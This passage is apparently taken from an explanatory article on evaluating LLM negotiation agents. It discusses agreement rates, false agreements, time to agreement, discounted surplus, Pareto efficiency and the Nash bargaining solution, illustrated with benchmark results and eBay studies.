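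The program never accepts an offer beyond its limit. Within the limit, its chance of accepting rises with the quality of the offer, its own urgency and the approach of the deadline. It also depends on how fast the agent has been conceding. If the program makes a counter-offer, it moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − limit) + random noise.

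With λ = 0.2, a seller with a limit of 60 that last asked for 90 would now ask for about 84. Urgency raises λ, while large recent concessions by the agent lower it, so an agent that concedes quickly gets smaller concessions in return. The program corrects any price that would cross its limit or take back an earlier concession. The program walks away only after a grace period, and only if the agent's current offer is beyond the program's limit.

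Six families of counterpart differ in how strongly they react to the agent and in what their messages reveal:

| Family | What drives its behaviour | What its messages reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mainly its own type | Its stance |
| Taciturn | Mainly its own type | Nothing |
| Expressive | Largely the agent's recent moves | Its stance |
| Strategic | Largely the agent's recent moves | Nothing |
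| Stochastic | A mixture, with very noisy prices | Weak and unreliable clues |
| Adversarial | Hardball tactics, usually with an aggressive stance | Constant pressure |

Each family has 100 ordinary feasible cases, 100 feasible cases with a more urgent counterpart, and 100 no-deal cases, for a total of 1,800 negotiations per agent, 1,200 of them feasible. The agent buys in half of the negotiations and makes the first offer in half, and every agent faces the same hidden types in the same order. For comparison, the researchers ran three simple rules that give up 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer.

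### Nearly equal agreement rates, very different value

A selection of the results shows how little the agreement rates reveal:

| Agent | Raw agreement rate | Feasible agreement rate | Average share per deal | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.4% | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.4% | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 |
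| GPT-5.4 | 66.3% | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 66.6% | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| 30% rule | 66.6% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| 1% rule | 61.5% | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.8% | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

The false agreement rate was zero for 12 of the 13 models and for all three rules. The other model, Qwen3.6-Plus, made one false agreement in 600 no-deal cases. The models therefore differed mainly in the value of their deals and, for GPT-4o-mini, in missed deals.

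Doubao and the 30% rule, a program of a few lines, both come within a tenth of a point of the ideal raw agreement rate of 66.7%. In a zone 40 wide, however, their surplus efficiencies correspond to average gains of about 21 and 15, compared with 28 for Claude Opus 4.6. A firm that chose among the three by agreement rate would pick one of the two worse bargainers.

The feasible agreement rate does show GPT-4o-mini's failure to close deals, since it missed nearly half of the possible ones. In one of these, it was selling with a limit of 30.9 to a buyer who could pay 51.6. It asked for 90, received one counter-offer and walked away. Its average share per deal was higher than the 1% rule's, but the rule gained more overall because it closed 92% of the feasible cases. If GPT-4o-mini had closed every feasible case at its usual share, its surplus efficiency would have risen to 0.36, still slightly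 below the 30% rule's, so it needed to improve both its agreement rate and its share per deal.

The ranking at the top of the table depends on how the evaluator weights the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 leads on surplus efficiency, but GLM-5.1 won slightly more in total, about 21,050 price points against 20,900. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.1's results also show how an agent can close fewer deals but get a larger share of each. It closed every feasible case as a buyer and only 90.2% as a seller, but as a seller its share per deal was 11.5 points higher and its surplus efficiency about 4 points higher.

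Some large effects barely change the agreement rate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the counterpart's messages and left only its prices, Claude Opus 4.6's share per deal in the ordinary feasible cases rose from 0.678 to 0.718, while its agreement rate fell from 98.8% to 98.3%. All 13 models also won less from counterparts whose messages revealed their stance than from those whose messages revealed nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages lead agents to concede too much and that pressure makes them brittle.

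Perhaps the clearest case against maximising agreement is an experiment in which an automatic optimiser revised the strategy advice in GPT-5's prompt. The agent was scored on its share of the surplus when a deal was feasible and got full marks for walking away when none was, with a penalty for breaking the rules. Before the penalty, the average score on 1,800 new negotiations rose from 0.674 to 0.776. The raw agreement rate fell by about 7 percentage points, which means that GPT-5 gave up roughly one possible deal in ten and still earned more for its principal. An evaluator who chose prompts by agreement rate would have kept the old one. The old prompt was also better for the simulated counterparts, which lost some deals entirely under the new one and got worse terms in others.

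No agent should be expected to reach a surplus efficiency of 1, since that would mean getting the counterpart's exact limit every time. GPT-5's efficiency rose from 0.52 to 0.97 when the researchers told it the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, so much of the surplus that the better agents missed was hard to find without that information. GPT-4o-mini received the same information and stayed at about 0.18, so lack of information was not its main problem.

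### Why there were almost no false agreements

In a no-deal case, every price breaks at least one party's limit. The simulated counterpart never breaks its own, so a false agreement can happen only if the agent breaks its limit by enough to reach the counterpart's. The test makes this unlikely. The prompt gives the agent its limit as a number and lists never accepting a worse price among its "hard rules". Whenever there is an offer, the software also shows what the agent would gain or lose by accepting it, with a loss marked by a minus sign.

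A false agreement rate of zero is weak evidence that an agent recognizes when no deal is possible. The three simple rules scored zero without ever walking away, because the counterpart left or time ran out. Claude Opus 4.6 ended only 5.7% of the no-deal cases itself, and Kimi K2.6 ended 51%. GPT-4o-mini ended all of them, but it also walked away from almost half of the feasible cases, so it hardly distinguished between the two. It helps to record who ended each negotiation, because an agent that relies on the other side to leave may do much worse against a counterpart that keeps bargaining.

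Counting attempts to break the limit is also useful, because the false agreement rate misses attempts that the other side refuses. If a buyer with a limit of 45 offers 48 to a seller who needs 60, the buyer has broken its limit, but the seller will refuse. Qwen3.6-Plus offered or accepted a price beyond its own limit in 37 of the 600 no-deal cases, Grok 4.20 in 27 and GLM-5.1 in 24. Only one of these attempts became a deal. None of the three models did this in any of the 1,200 feasible cases, which suggests that they break their limits when offers within those limits keep failing. Nine of the 13 models made at most one such attempt in the no-deal cases, so most models still kept to their limits.

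If an agent makes no false agreements in 600 independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.5% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, it would make about 50 false agreements in 10,000 negotiations of this kind.

False agreements were far more common in Zhu and colleagues' land sale. The obstacle there was the use of the site, which agents couldn't detect by comparing two numbers, and either side could give way. The comparison isn't clean, because the models tested there included many weaker ones, but it fits the view that an explicit price limit and a disciplined counterpart account for much of the good behaviour in TERMS-Bench.

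When the counterpart can also accept a deal outside its limit, an evaluator should record whose limit each false agreement violated. If the agents agree on a price of 120 in the earlier no-deal case, only the buyer's agent has failed its principal. A single false agreement rate would count this as an error by both agents.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test with 11 of the models and prices based on 831 products sold on Amazon. The ranking by surplus efficiency was much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and no model made a false agreement. They conclude that product details make it easier to recognise a case where no deal is possible. The evidence for this is weak, because they compare the absence of false agreements in the new test with how often agents walked away in the old one, and ten of the 11 models had made no false agreements in the old test either.

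A limit can also be wrong. GPT-4o-mini and the 1% and 10% rules never broke their limits in the main test, but in the resale version, about a third of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 2.1% of the rules' deals lost money. Some of these losses may have occurred because the limit was a price per unit that left out the fixed overhead on each order. A small purchase could therefore lose money at a price the limit allowed. With a margin of 1 per unit, for example, an order of five units can't cover an overhead of 20.

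A harder test of walking away would have the agent work out its own limit from facts such as its costs and a standing offer from another supplier. The counterpart would keep bargaining past the point where an honest counterpart would have left.

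## Measuring time to agreement

An agent that never accepts a bad deal can still waste its principal's money by bargaining long after there is nothing left to gain. Evaluators usually measure this waste by time to agreement. The measure is easy to misread because it is defined only for negotiations that end in a deal. Its meaning also depends on the unit used.

### Rounds, messages, tokens and clock time

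Vente and colleagues note that researchers measure time to agreement either in real time or by the number of messages, and that message count may matter more where bandwidth is scarce. With language models, researchers can also count tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Developers usually pay by the token.

| Unit | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Comparing strategies under one protocol | Tests define a round differently |
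| Messages | Human attention, limited bandwidth | A long message counts the same as a short one |
| Tokens, or their price | Running costs | Prices differ between models and change often |
| Clock time | Real deadlines, people waiting for an agent or mediator to reply | Depends on hardware and on how fast the other side answers |

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* defines a round as one offer and the reply to it. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the agent and its counterpart can each make an offer in the same round, so ten rounds can contain about twice as many offers as ten rounds in the first paper.

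Token use usually rises faster than the number of messages, because a model processes the whole conversation again before adding each message. With messages of equal length, the two agents process 10 earlier messages in total over a five-message negotiation (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) and 45 over a ten-message one.

Clock time and the number of rounds can move in opposite directions, because a slow reply adds hours to a negotiation but tends to reduce the number of rounds. Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, studied millions of eBay negotiations in which buyers offered less than the list price and each offer was valid for 48 hours. The longer one party took to make a counter-offer, the fewer offers the two exchanged in all.

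An agent's performance can also depend on whether its deadline is set in seconds or in turns. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had copies of a model negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached agreement in 4% of its negotiations when it was told the limit only at the start, and in 32% when every turn also stated the seconds left. With a limit of five to nine turns instead, it reached agreement in 98% to 100%. An evaluator who used only turn limits would have badly overestimated how often the model reaches agreement within a time limit.

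Simulated speech took up most of the time on that clock. The software added time for each message at a rate of 150 words a minute, so the average negotiation of about 630 words used more than four minutes. Without this added time, the model closed 83% of its negotiations within a minute, even without being told how much time was left. Private reasoning also takes time. Qwen3-8B closed 31% of negotiations with reasoning switched off and none with it on, because it wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning before each message and ran out of time after a few turns. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may track time better.

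### Deals, walk-aways and deadlines

An impasse can be a deliberate walk-away or a missed deadline. The log should distinguish between them because they call for different fixes. Under turn limits, GPT-5.1-chat-latest failed to agree in 5 of 500 negotiations, and more turns would not have helped because each time one side had chosen its outside option before the turns ran out. In the self-play runs of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, all 24 failures occurred at the ten-round limit, so a higher limit might have helped.

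Data sets often merge different ways a negotiation can end. For example, Fong and Waisman count an expired eBay offer as declined. This makes sense for their purposes, but it hides whether the other person refused the offer or forgot about it.

Zhang and colleagues model the hazard of walking away, which is the chance that a negotiator leaves in a given round if it has not already left. After the grace period, their simulated counterpart's hazard depends on how far the agent's offer falls short and how late it comes. An evaluator can estimate an agent's own hazard by dividing the number of times it walked away in a round by the number of negotiations still open when the round began. If the hazard is about the same in feasible and no-deal cases, the agent is not distinguishing between them.

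### Counting the unfinished negotiations

Suppose two agents each face 100 feasible cases with a limit of ten rounds per case. Agent P settles 50 in 3 rounds each and never settles the rest. Agent Q settles 50 in 3 rounds each and 40 in 8 rounds each, and leaves 10 unsettled.

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 50% | 90% |
| Average rounds, settled cases only | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Average rounds, unsettled cases counted as 10 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
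| Discounted surplus per case | 8.1 | 11.9 |

Q matches P on the first 50 cases and makes 40 more deals, yet Q looks slower when time is averaged over settled cases. This is because the 40 extra deals raise Q's average, and P's average leaves out the cases P failed to settle.

A simple remedy is to cap the average at the deadline by counting every unsettled case as the full ten rounds:

capped mean = (rounds used in settled cases + 10 × unsettled cases) / all cases.

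For P this is (150 + 500) / 100 = 6.5, and for Q it is (150 + 320 + 100) / 100 = 5.7. The capped mean depends on the deadline. With a limit of 20 rounds and the same deals, P would average 11.5 and Q 6.7, so only results with the same limit are comparable. The calculation should also leave out no-deal cases, because including them would penalise an agent for correctly refusing to settle.

When an agent walks away early, its capped mean time to agreement can exceed the average length of its negotiations. If P abandoned its 50 hopeless cases after round 3, its negotiations would last 3 rounds on average, but its capped time to agreement would still be 6.5 because those cases never produced a deal. Average length measures the effort P spends, while capped time measures how long its principal waits for a deal, so a report should state which one it gives.

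Cumulative curves show more than any average. One curve gives the share of cases that have reached a deal by each round, another gives the share that have ended in a walk-away, and the remainder are still open. The deal curves for P and Q both rise to 50% at round 3, but P's stays there while Q's rises to 90% at round 8. The deal curve also gives the capped mean, which is the sum of the shares of cases without a deal at the start of each round. For Q, that is three rounds at 100%, five at 50% and two at 10%, or 5.7 rounds.

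Deals and walk-aways are competing outcomes, since either one rules out the other. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to draw such curves in medical research, gives the wrong answer if an evaluator treats walk-aways as cases whose outcomes were not observed. Suppose Q's ten unsettled cases had ended in walk-aways in round 5. All 40 cases still open in round 8 settle in that round, so the method would estimate that 100% of negotiations reach a deal by then, when the true figure is 90%. The method is better suited to negotiations that a software crash cut short, which might well have continued to a deal.

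The last row of the table uses discounted surplus, which combines the value of a deal with the time it took. If a deal in round *r* gives the principal a surplus *s*, its discounted value is

*s* × δ^(*r* − 1),

where δ, the discount factor, is the fraction of value that remains after each extra round. An impasse counts as zero. With *s* = 20 and δ = 0.9, a deal in round 3 is worth 16.2 and one in round 8 is worth about 9.6. P therefore earns 8.1 per case and Q 11.9.

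Discount factors from different papers may not mean the same thing. In Vente and colleagues' formula, time runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, so with a δ of 0.9, a deal at the deadline keeps 90% of its value. If the same δ applies per round instead, a deal in round 10 keeps only 39%.

### When delay is waste and when it carries information

The best-known theory of bargaining over time, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982), predicts no delay at all. Two parties take turns proposing how to split a surplus, with no deadline, and each knows how much the other loses by waiting. Suppose both have the discount factor δ and the party making an offer can secure a share *x*. A responder who refuses will make the next offer and get *x* of a surplus that has shrunk to δ. The first party must therefore offer δ*x* right away, which leaves it with

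*x* = 1 − δ*x*, so *x* = 1 / (1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, the party that makes the first offer gets about 53% of the total gain. In the earlier feasible case (seller's limit 60, buyer's limit 100), a seller making the first offer would ask for about 81, and the buyer would accept. If they agreed on the same price in round 3 instead, each would lose 19% of its gain.

When the discount factors differ, the first party's share is (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is its own factor and δ₂ is the other party's. If the first party's factor is 0.9 and the other's is 0.4, the first party gets 94%. If the factors are swapped, it gets 16%. The more patient party gets better terms even though nobody waits, because both know it could wait.

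Delay can be useful when limits are private, because it can signal them. Suppose a buyer offers 80, and the seller can expect 82 by waiting another round. With δ = 0.9, a seller with a limit of 60 gains 20 now or 22 × 0.9 = 19.8 later, so it accepts. A seller with a limit of 78 gains 2 now or 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 later, so it waits. The buyer can infer from the delay that the seller's limit is probably high. Fong and Waisman use a model by Peter Cramton (1992) in which both parties can signal their limits by delaying.

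Whether delay reveals a seller's limit depends on how waiting reduces the seller's gain. If each round reduced each seller's gain by a flat 1 instead of by a tenth, both sellers would wait and the buyer would learn nothing. Laboratory experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether people interpret delay as the theory predicts, so a slow reply is uncertain evidence of a party's limit.

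### When another round is worth its cost

Rubinstein also considered a fixed cost for each offer, which may describe everyday haggling better. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) examined 25 million eBay negotiations and found that people were more willing to go back and forth over expensive items. This fits a fixed cost, since an extra offer takes about as much effort for a $10 item as for a $500 one.

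When each round has a fixed cost, an agent should stop once the expected further gain is less than the cost of the rounds needed to get it. Suppose the buyer with a limit of 100 has an offer of 80 and expects the seller to move a fifth of the remaining way towards 60 each round. The next prices would be 76, 72.80 and 70.24, which add gains of 4, 3.20 and 2.56. If a round costs 3, the buyer should wait two rounds and accept 72.80. Its net gain is then 27.20 − 6 = 21.20, compared with 20 if it accepts at once and 20.76 if it waits a third round. In practice, the buyer has to estimate the seller's pace from earlier offers.

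Looking only one round ahead can make an agent stop too soon. After round 3, agent Q has 50 open cases, and none of them will settle before round 8. The expected gain from round 4 alone is zero, but continuing gives an 80% chance of a deal. If each deal is worth 20, that chance is worth 16 on average. Continuing takes an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4 further rounds, so it is worthwhile if a round costs less than about 2.96. At a higher cost, an agent that settled the first 50 cases and then stopped would earn more than Q, despite its much lower agreement rate. After round 8, Q's remaining ten cases will never settle, so the last two rounds of each are wasted whatever a round costs.

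### Models against a theoretical benchmark

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Liang and Xu, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), and the seller considers the two equally likely. The parties alternate offers for up to ten rounds and earn nothing if they fail to agree.

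The researchers varied the level of demand, who made the first offer, and the discount factors, which both agents knew. The four pairs of buyer and seller discount factors were 0.9/0.9, 0.7/0.9, 0.4/0.9 and 0.9/0.4. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with itself 15 times in each of the 16 conditions, making 2,160 negotiations. Further experiments, including pairings of different models, brought the total to 9,840.

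The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability. When the buyer opens, the parties agree in round 1. When the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts immediately, while one with low demand makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round 2. The seller learns from this one-round delay that demand is low. The average time to agreement is 1.25 rounds.

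The table gives the self-play results, with efficiency (the share of the largest possible joint surplus) before and after deducting the cost of delay.

| | Agreement rate | Rounds | Efficiency | Discounted efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
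| Benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

The models come close to the benchmark on agreement and efficiency but fall 30 points short when efficiency is discounted for delay. Liang and Xu calculate the loss from delay as the difference between the two efficiency figures, which is 21% to 34% of the largest possible surplus, depending on the discount factors. Poor terms and failed deals bring the total shortfall to between 25% and 39%. Few negotiations failed, so counting them as ten rounds instead of leaving them out changes the overall average by less than 0.1 rounds.

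Discounting for delay changes the models' ranking. Qwen3-Max had an efficiency of 98.7% but took 3.75 rounds, and its discounted efficiency was only 50.8%, the lowest of the nine models. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model, also reached 98.7% but took 2.45 rounds, and its discounted efficiency was 79.3%. Liang and Xu suggest that capable models use extra rounds to search for better contracts, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's results show that a model can find good contracts without them. Giving GPT-5.2 more reasoning effort also reduced the number of rounds without a significant change in efficiency, though the extra reasoning uses more tokens.

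Qwen3-Max gave buyers 91% of the surplus on average, which may explain part of its low score. The study discounts each party's profit by that party's own factor. At round 3, an impatient buyer with a factor of 0.4 keeps 16% of its profit, while a seller with a factor of 0.9 keeps 81%. An even split would preserve about 49% of the joint surplus, but a split that gave the buyer 90% would preserve only 23%.

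The discounted figures are also a stress test, as Liang and Xu acknowledge. A round between two programs takes seconds, and few firms lose a tenth of a contract's value in that time. Undiscounted efficiency is probably a better guide for a firm whose agents finish within minutes, while discounting matters more if a person has to approve every offer. The models responded only modestly to a stated cost of delay, averaging 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9 and 4.02 rounds without discounting.

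### What patience earns

Patience had a much larger effect on who got the surplus. In the same study, buyers took 71% when they were the patient side (0.9 against 0.4) and 40% when they were the impatient side (0.4 against 0.9). The benchmark predicts about 91% and 13%, so the results moved in the predicted direction but stayed closer to an even split.

A principal can also tell its agent to act more or less patiently than the principal really is. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt stated 0.9. But when the true factor was 0.9, five of the nine did better as buyers if the prompt stated a lower, less patient one. The other side always knew the stated factor, so these results may not hold when the other side doesn't know it.

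Backus and colleagues classed eBay buyers as patient if they later chose the slowest shipping. For used goods, these buyers paid 7.2 percentage points less, relative to a reference price, than other buyers. The gap was 5.7 points after accounting for the experience of both buyer and seller, and new goods showed no clear difference. Slow shipping is usually cheaper, though, so these buyers may have haggled harder because they were thriftier, rather than more patient.

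Fong and Waisman come closer to measuring the effect of delay itself. They use a person's delays in earlier, unrelated negotiations to predict how long that person will take in the current one, which helps separate the effect of a slow reply from the qualities of the item. Doubling a seller's delay raised the final price by about $0.74 relative to the buyer's first offer, but lowered the chance of a sale by 1.3 percentage points, from roughly 30%. On these figures, waiting is profitable only if the seller's surplus from a sale is below about $16. A seller who can easily find another buyer loses less when a negotiation fails, so waiting is profitable more often. Fong and Waisman found no such effects on sales or prices when the buyer delayed, and they cannot tell whether people delayed on purpose.

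The published version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* reports that a third of eBay negotiations end in immediate agreement, while most of the others end in delayed agreement or no agreement. Many buyers may be settling too early. *The Science of the Deal* (2022) describes a learned buying agent that opens lower than human buyers and bargains longer. Simple strategies based on this agent bought more items at lower prices, so in this setting patience improved both the agreement rate and the terms.

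Green and Plunkett (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, trained their agent against a model of human behaviour built from past eBay negotiations, because they could not make millions of real offers. Real sellers might respond differently, especially if they met such agents often. An extra offer also takes a program almost no time, while the person on the other side has to read and answer it, so an evaluator who counts only the agent's time will underestimate the burden of long negotiations.

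## Measuring how good the agreement is

A quick agreement can still be worth far less than another deal the two sides could have made. Surplus efficiency measures how much of the available gain one agent won. When a contract settles several issues, an evaluator also needs to know whether the parties found the trades that make both better off.

### A deal over two issues

Suppose a buyer and a seller have agreed on the price but not on when to deliver or pay. The buyer values early delivery at 40 and later payment at 10. The seller values immediate payment at 40 and late delivery at 10. Each side values the alternative on each issue at 0 and its outside option at 5.

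| Deal | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early delivery, payment now | 40 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| Early delivery, later payment | 50 | 0 | 45 | −5 |
| Late delivery, payment now | 0 | 50 | −5 | 45 |
| Late delivery, later payment | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Late delivery with later payment gives each side 10. Both would accept it, since 10 is more than 5, and the negotiation would count as a success in the log. But early delivery with payment now would give each side 40. To reach that deal, each has to give up something worth 10 in return for something worth 40, and neither can tell from its own preferences that the other would agree to the swap.

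### Pareto efficiency and the distance to the frontier

A deal is Pareto efficient when no other possible deal is better for one party and worse for none. Late delivery with later payment is not efficient, because early delivery with payment now is better for both parties. The other three deals are efficient. For example, any change from early delivery with later payment that helps the seller leaves the buyer at least 10 worse off. The seller should still refuse that deal, because its outside option is better. Pareto efficiency compares deals only with each other, so an evaluator has to check separately that each side gains from the deal.

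When agents bargain only over price, every price in the zone of possible agreement is Pareto efficient, because a dollar more for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. Zhu and colleagues call this the constant-sum case. In the earlier example with limits of 60 and 100, an agent that sells at 61 and one that sells at 99 both get a perfect score for Pareto efficiency. The measure can therefore distinguish between agents only when they negotiate over several issues.

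The Pareto frontier is the set of all efficient deals. If a deal is not on it, an evaluator can measure how far away it is. Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020), in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, use the straight-line distance to the nearest efficient deal, with the two parties' utilities as coordinates:

distance to frontier = min over efficient deals ω* of √[(*u*₁(ω) − *u*₁(ω*))² + (*u*₂(ω) − *u*₂(ω*))²].

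Late delivery with later payment is √(30² + 30²) = 42.4 from the deal that gives 40 and 40, and √(40² + 10²) = 41.2 from the deal that gives 50 and 0. The nearest efficient deal is therefore one the seller should refuse. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring only to efficient deals that both sides would accept.

Renting and colleagues ran a tournament of 38,080 negotiations between 17 rule-based agents, with utilities from 0 to 1 and nothing for either side if the talks failed. Four of the agents show how little the distance reveals about an agent's own success:

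| Agent | Own utility | Other side's utility | Distance to frontier | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Agent (the winner) | 0.795 | 0.566 | 0.087 | 92.2% |
| RandomDance | 0.737 | 0.716 | 0.024 | 99.8% |
| HardlinerParty | 0.496 | 0.240 | 0.507 | 49.6% |
| RandomCounterOfferParty | 0.440 | 0.957 | 0.045 | 100% |

RandomCounterOfferParty always reached a deal, and its deals were closer to the frontier than the winner's, but it earned the least of all 17 agents. It gave the other side nearly everything, and a deal that gives one party its favourite outcome is usually efficient.

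HardlinerParty's average distance is large for a different reason. Almost all of it comes from failed negotiations, which count as zero for both sides. The agent agreed in 49.6% of its negotiations and averaged 0.496 over all of them, so it must have received almost exactly 1, its best possible result, whenever it agreed. Those deals were probably efficient too. Its average distance is therefore not comparable with an average over completed deals.

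### Joint surplus and the Nash product

Joint surplus is 70 for early delivery with payment now and 10 for late delivery with later payment. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* measures efficiency as a deal's share of the largest joint surplus available, so the late-delivery deal scores 10/70, or 14%. Using utility instead of surplus would raise its score to 20/80, or 25%, because the 5 that each side could get elsewhere would count as a gain from the deal.

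The sum doesn't depend on who gets what. The Nash product does, because it multiplies the surpluses instead of adding them:

Nash product = (*u*₁(ω) − *b*₁) × (*u*₂(ω) − *b*₂),

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the values of the outside options. The deal with the largest product is the Nash bargaining solution. It comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, who asked what two rational and equally skilled bargainers should agree on if each fully knows the other's preferences. Nash set three conditions for the answer:

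- No other possible deal is better for both parties.
- If the parties' positions are symmetric, they gain equally.
- Ruling out deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change their choice.

Only the deal with the largest product meets all three conditions. We can choose each party's scale so that this deal gives both a gain of 1. No deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and the first one, which Nash also counts as a possible deal, could have a product above 1. All the possible deals therefore fit inside a larger symmetric set in which the gains never add up to more than 2. The first two conditions select a gain of 1 for each party in that set, and the third keeps this choice when the extra deals are removed.

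The deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains may not have the largest sum. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter goods. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product, gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. If Bill kept his ball instead of giving it to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4, so the sum would rise from 17 to 18 but the product would fall from 60 to 56.

When two parties are dividing money, the Nash solution gives them equal profits. In the price example, this happens at a price of 80, where the product of their profits is 20 × 20 = 400. At a price of 95, the product is only 35 × 5 = 175. For agents that bargain only over price, differences in the product therefore reflect only how evenly they split the surplus.

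Evaluators also report the straight-line distance from a deal to the Nash solution. The two-issue example gives these results:

| Deal | Joint surplus | Nash product | Distance to frontier | Distance to Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early delivery, payment now | 70 | 1,225 | 0 | 0 |
| Early delivery, later payment | 40 | −225 | 0 | 41.2 |
| Late delivery, payment now | 40 | −225 | 0 | 41.2 |
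| Late delivery, later payment | 10 | 25 | 41.2 | 42.4 |

Late delivery with later payment is one of only two deals that both sides should accept, but it ranks last on every measure except the Nash product. The Nash product can also mislead, because two losses multiply to a positive number. In the earlier no-deal case, a price of 90 leaves each side 10 worse off than no deal, yet its Nash product is +100. An evaluator should discard any deal that leaves either side worse off than no deal before comparing the rest.

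*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) keeps the two steps apart. It reports the share of deals that leave neither party below its outside option, and separately a "Nash efficiency", which is the average Nash product achieved divided by the average of the best possible products. This ratio averages the products before dividing, so cases with high stakes dominate it. It also falls steeply as deals get worse. Late delivery with later payment gives each side a seventh of what it could have had, but its Nash efficiency is 25/1,225, or 2%. Taking the square root gives 14%, or one seventh, which is one reason to prefer the geometric mean, √(*s*₁ × *s*₂), which Vente and colleagues also describe.

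### Unknown utilities, changed scales and uneven splits

All of these measures require knowing both parties' utilities, which is rarely possible outside a test. With real parties, an evaluator can instead look for a better deal after they have agreed and see whether both accept it. Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure in 1985 and called it "post-settlement settlement". Yang and Nyarko (2026) tried it with a language model in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. Once a pair had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a new contract, which replaced the old one only if both accepted.

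Both people accepted the new contract in 65 of 75 pairs. It had the same price as the old one in 73 of the 75, and it typically added terms on payment, timing and the transfer of the domain. The acceptances suggest that most of the original deals were inefficient. The evidence is not conclusive, since people may accept a proposal because it comes from a neutral party and looks like an improvement. The procedure doesn't require anyone to write down a utility function, and an evaluator could also use it on deals made by agents, with their principals deciding whether to accept.

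The procedure is much weaker as proof that a deal was efficient, because a pair that finds no improvement may not have looked hard enough. Yang and Nyarko describe an earlier study with the negotiation system *Inspire*, in which 163 pairs had reached deals known to be inefficient. Only 52 of these pairs entered the second stage, and only 21 improved their deal. The pairs had to reopen the negotiation themselves, which may explain much of the difference.

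Changing the scale of one party's utility can also change the results. Suppose the evaluator multiplies all of the buyer's numbers by ten, as if counting in dimes instead of dollars. The joint surplus becomes 350 + 35 = 385 for early delivery with payment and 450 − 5 = 445 for early delivery with later payment. The deal that the seller should refuse now has the largest sum, although nobody's preferences have changed. Distances also change. Pareto efficiency and the ranking by Nash product stay the same, the latter because every product is multiplied by ten.

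Where the evaluator can't measure both utilities in money, the usual remedy is to put them on a common scale:

normalised utility = (*u* − *b*) / (*u*_best − *b*).

A party then scores 0 at its outside option and 1 at its ideal deal. In the example, the buyer's ideal deal is worth 50, so early delivery with payment now scores 35/45, or 0.78. If the evaluator counts only deals the seller would accept, the buyer's best deal is worth 40 and the same contract scores 1. Papers should state which version they use. Normalising also gives both parties equal weight, even if one has a thousand times as much money at stake.

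Finally, efficiency doesn't measure how the parties split the gains. The standard remedy is to report a measure of the split as well, such as the smaller of the two surpluses, the Nash product or the distance to the Nash solution. Vente and colleagues also mention the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the efficient deal that gives each party the same fraction of its own best result. Each of these is based on a particular idea of fairness. The people involved may have a different one, which evaluators can learn only by surveying them. A firm that wants its agent to bargain hard may also accept a large distance from the Nash solution. The winner of Renting and colleagues' tournament was further from the Nash solution than RandomDance was (0.407 against 0.344).

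### Many agreements and few efficient ones in AgenticPay

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticPay, a benchmark first released in February 2026. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. Agents see pictures and descriptions of a product and negotiate a complete contract that sets the price and several other terms, such as the return policy or the length of a lease. Each negotiation lasts up to 20 rounds, and the same model plays the buyers and the sellers.

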